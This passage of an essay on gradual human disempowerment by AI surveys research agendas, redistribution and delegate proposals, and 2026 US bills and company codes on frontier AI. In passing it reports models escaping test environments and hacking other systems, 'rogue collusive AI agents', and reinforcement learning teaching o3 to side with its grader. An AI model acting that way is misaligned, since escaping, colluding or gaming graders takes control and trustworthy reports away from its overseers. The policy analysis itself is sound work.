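A few months after the paper, Raymond Douglas published a list of projects, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), and put indicators like these high on it. Of the projects he was not working on, this was the one he most wished he could do himself. For many of the projects, he thought a smart, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress in 10 to 20 hours.

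Legislatures could also limit what AI systems own and decide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, keeping AI out of some roles, and restricting its ownership of assets. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Countries with strict rules could also fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be those where people have the least influence. Douglas calls red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term".

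By that reasoning, a ban on ownership by AI systems should last longer than most limits. The ban would cost companies little because they would keep the profits themselves, while mandatory human review costs them much more.

Governments could tax AI revenue progressively to support people and subsidize human work in important sectors. The tax could fail if companies move abroad or successfully lobby against it, and it works only if the government still wants to spend the money on its citizens.

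AI delegates would give people representation instead of income. If a city published a 4,000-page development plan, a bus driver's delegate could read it overnight, find the paragraph about closing her depot and file an objection. AI developers would have to build delegates that are loyal to her, and the city would have to accept submissions from them. Tom Davidson thinks giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could fix many of the oversight problems in the 2025 paper.

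Douglas thinks perfect bargaining between such delegates would greatly weaken many of the dangers, but not all. Delegates help people use the leverage they already have, but don't give them more. Suppose a datacenter would earn its owner $10 million and do $12 million of damage to 10,000 neighbors, or $1,200 each. If their delegates could bargain at no cost, the neighbors could pay the owner $11 million to build elsewhere, and everyone would be better off. But that offer takes $1,100 from each neighbor, and if they have no money, the datacenter goes ahead however good their delegates are. If the law gives them a right to refuse the datacenter, the owner has to pay them for permission to build it.

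Bargaining also doesn't help much against technology that makes people harm themselves. Douglas gives certain drugs as an example, and warns that readers who see only a competition problem may think dealing with competition would solve everything.

Kulveit and colleagues also call for faster and more representative democratic procedures. They aren't sure that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because a state that follows public opinion closely is more vulnerable if AI-made culture distorts that opinion. They suggest forecasting tools as well, such as conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what would happen if a policy were adopted.

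Douglas also lists AI that complements people instead of replacing them. He thinks the period when a person with AI outperforms AI alone is a particularly good time to get useful things done, so developers should try to extend it. One commenter doubted that this would delay full automation by much, since better tools for workers also attract investment in AI generally. Another argued that most of the money is in replacing people, because automating 90% of the tasks in a job captures almost none of the value.

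### Studying whole systems

The most ambitious part of the agenda is research on how people, institutions and AI systems shape one another. In 2021 Andrew Critch recommended drawing on established fields, including the study of multiple learning agents and of how groups make fair choices. He thought one more careful researcher would do more good studying how AI-assisted companies and countries bargain than working on alignment, which large companies already had reasons to fund.

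Douglas suggests simulating hundreds of AI agents to see which ideas spread among them and how well the agents escape bad arrangements that none of them can change alone. Such simulations could mislead, since a group made up only of AI agents may behave differently from a society that also includes people.

Douglas also wants a theory that could explain, for example, why power under the US Constitution doesn't all end up in one place. Game theory usually takes the players and their aims as given. But citizens shape their government while schools, laws and media shape what citizens want, so giving individuals more power might not be enough. He thinks working out a good theory could be dangerous, because it might set off a scramble for power.

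### Where the agendas conflict

Obedient AI is a good defense against influence-seeking systems, but it also helps a ruler who no longer needs citizens. For example, police robots that never resist correction are safer than ones that do, yet they will arrest the opposition when told to.

Developers could partly resolve this by building robots that always let authorized people switch them off but can refuse other orders, such as arresting a member of parliament without a warrant. A soldier can similarly accept dismissal but refuse to fire on a crowd. But a ruler needs months to replace a regiment, and the new recruits may have relatives in the crowd, whereas updating the robots' software might take an afternoon. The right to refuse therefore protects people only if the ruler can't retrain the robots without other people's cooperation.

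A company that keeps people involved in every decision preserves their influence only until a faster competitor takes its business. Suppose the company makes 10,000 decisions a day and each review takes two hours. Reviewing them all would take 2,500 full-time staff. If only 20 of the decisions are hard to reverse, five people could review those. A law requiring human review of only those 20 would be cheap to obey and would help prevent a sudden disaster. It would do much less to prevent gradual drift, which can come from the other 9,980 decisions.

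Davidson, who favors handing decisions to well-aligned AI, also objects that many of the 2025 paper's proposals lean toward keeping people in them anyway.

Redistribution relieves poverty but makes people depend more on the state. Subsidized jobs may not solve this, because they can protect income without protecting leverage. If the government pays a hospital to keep human nurses whom machines could replace, the hospital can use the machines during a strike. Subsidies would do more for leverage in jobs where people can stop an abuse of power by refusing to cooperate, such as those of soldiers, judges and election officials. The jobs would have to be real, though, because a ruler can ignore a refusal from soldiers whose role is only ceremonial.

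The agendas also differ on whether to concentrate AI development. Douglas guesses that putting it all in one nationalized laboratory would reduce racing and so make misaligned AI less likely. The same step could make a coup easier and leave citizens weaker against the state. In OpenAI's November 30, 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman list preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition. The 2025 paper treats competition mainly as what erodes human influence.

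### Laws and codes in 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

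The arguments for these policies are mostly about AI systems that misbehave. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate in December and warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited similar incidents when they asked for mandatory standards and independent audits.

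The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which scaled requirements such as audits and incident reports to the developer's size and aimed to avoid rules that differ from state to state. None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws.

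The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That provision wouldn't make developers liable when an AI replaces a town's workforce as its owner intended.

One part of the SAFE AI Act does address incentives. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. If every American company has to keep people involved, none of them loses to a domestic rival by doing so. This is the kind of deal the boards in Critch's story couldn't make, although it covers only companies that build AI, not the far larger number that use it.

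Domestic limits would leave foreign rivals free to continue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that these limits would slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable. They wrote soon after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make such pacing possible.

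Microsoft has taken a voluntary approach. In September, THE Journal reported on the company's draft code of conduct for its own models, which puts human control above capability and finishing tasks. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The code addresses AI motives, but it does not ensure that the people in control depend on anyone else.

### Capability limits

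Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, but too harsh if someone else decides.

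Their suggested measure is *perplexity*, the text-prediction score that Pachocki (2026) had recommended a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores mean better predictions.

Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, so a cap on it would leave them free to improve models afterwards. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress this would allow, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast among models with equal perplexity as among the best downloadable reasoning models overall. If the same holds at the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

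In reply to OpenAI, Anthropic's Kaplan agreed that people must oversee any AI that improves itself, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and that a cap would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. That shift could be a serious drawback for a limit meant to keep AI under control. Reinforcement learning taught o3 to side with its grader, and more of it could encourage one of the motives that make AI hard to control.

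The table sorts these measures by the cause they address:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Against bad AI motives | Against bad incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Enacted | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Little |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Evaluations, but no binding federal standards | Little |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | Government approval before release | Same hurdle for every developer |
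| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing and binding standards | Limits on the pace of development, required human oversight |
| Microsoft's code | Draft, not yet used in training | Models accept shutdown and follow rules | None |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | Safeguards before each new level | Rivals hold back together |

The entries in the last column restrain competition between AI developers. None of them gives a bus driver or a nurse more bargaining power.

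The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of Congress released in June, came somewhat closer because it also covered workforce development and AI literacy, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Training could keep people useful for longer, but it wouldn't give them leverage once machines could do the new jobs too. In July the sponsors turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as covering independent audits and transparency reports. The taxes on AI use that researchers have proposed would address leverage more directly, if governments adopted them while they still needed their citizens.

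### Should work on gradual problems wait?

Davidson thinks most of this work on incentives can be postponed because gradual disempowerment is slow enough to leave time to respond. In the extreme case where everyone is losing badly, everyone would also have a strong reason to fix it. He considers work on AI takeovers and coups urgent because either may be impossible to stop by the time anyone sees it coming, since powerful AI systems or people would be fighting back.

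Whether it is better to wait depends on how quickly people lose leverage, meaning the ability to act on what they learn. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI help doubles the productivity of work on the problem every year, and that the work is worth its productivity multiplied by the leverage people have left. If people lose 20% of their leverage each year, a year's work will be worth about ten times as much in five years as it is today. If they lose half each year, it will be worth the same, and if they lose 70%, it will be worth only about 8% as much.

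Douglas partly agrees with Davidson. His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned, highly capable AI to work out how to align a whole civilization. But he sees no harm in trying earlier, and he wants any upheaval the answer causes to happen while people still have a decent amount of influence.

Waiting makes more sense for some projects than for others. A mathematical theory of institutions will probably be easier to develop with better AI, and little is lost if it arrives in 2030 instead of 2027. Measurements of human influence need a baseline from before that influence changes, which researchers can't easily reconstruct later. Rules also take time, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

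Rules that protect citizens' leverage are also easiest to win while politicians need votes. Hashim and colleagues report a poll in which voters wanted the next US president to back an AI slowdown, and candidates in 2028 will still have a reason to care what voters want.
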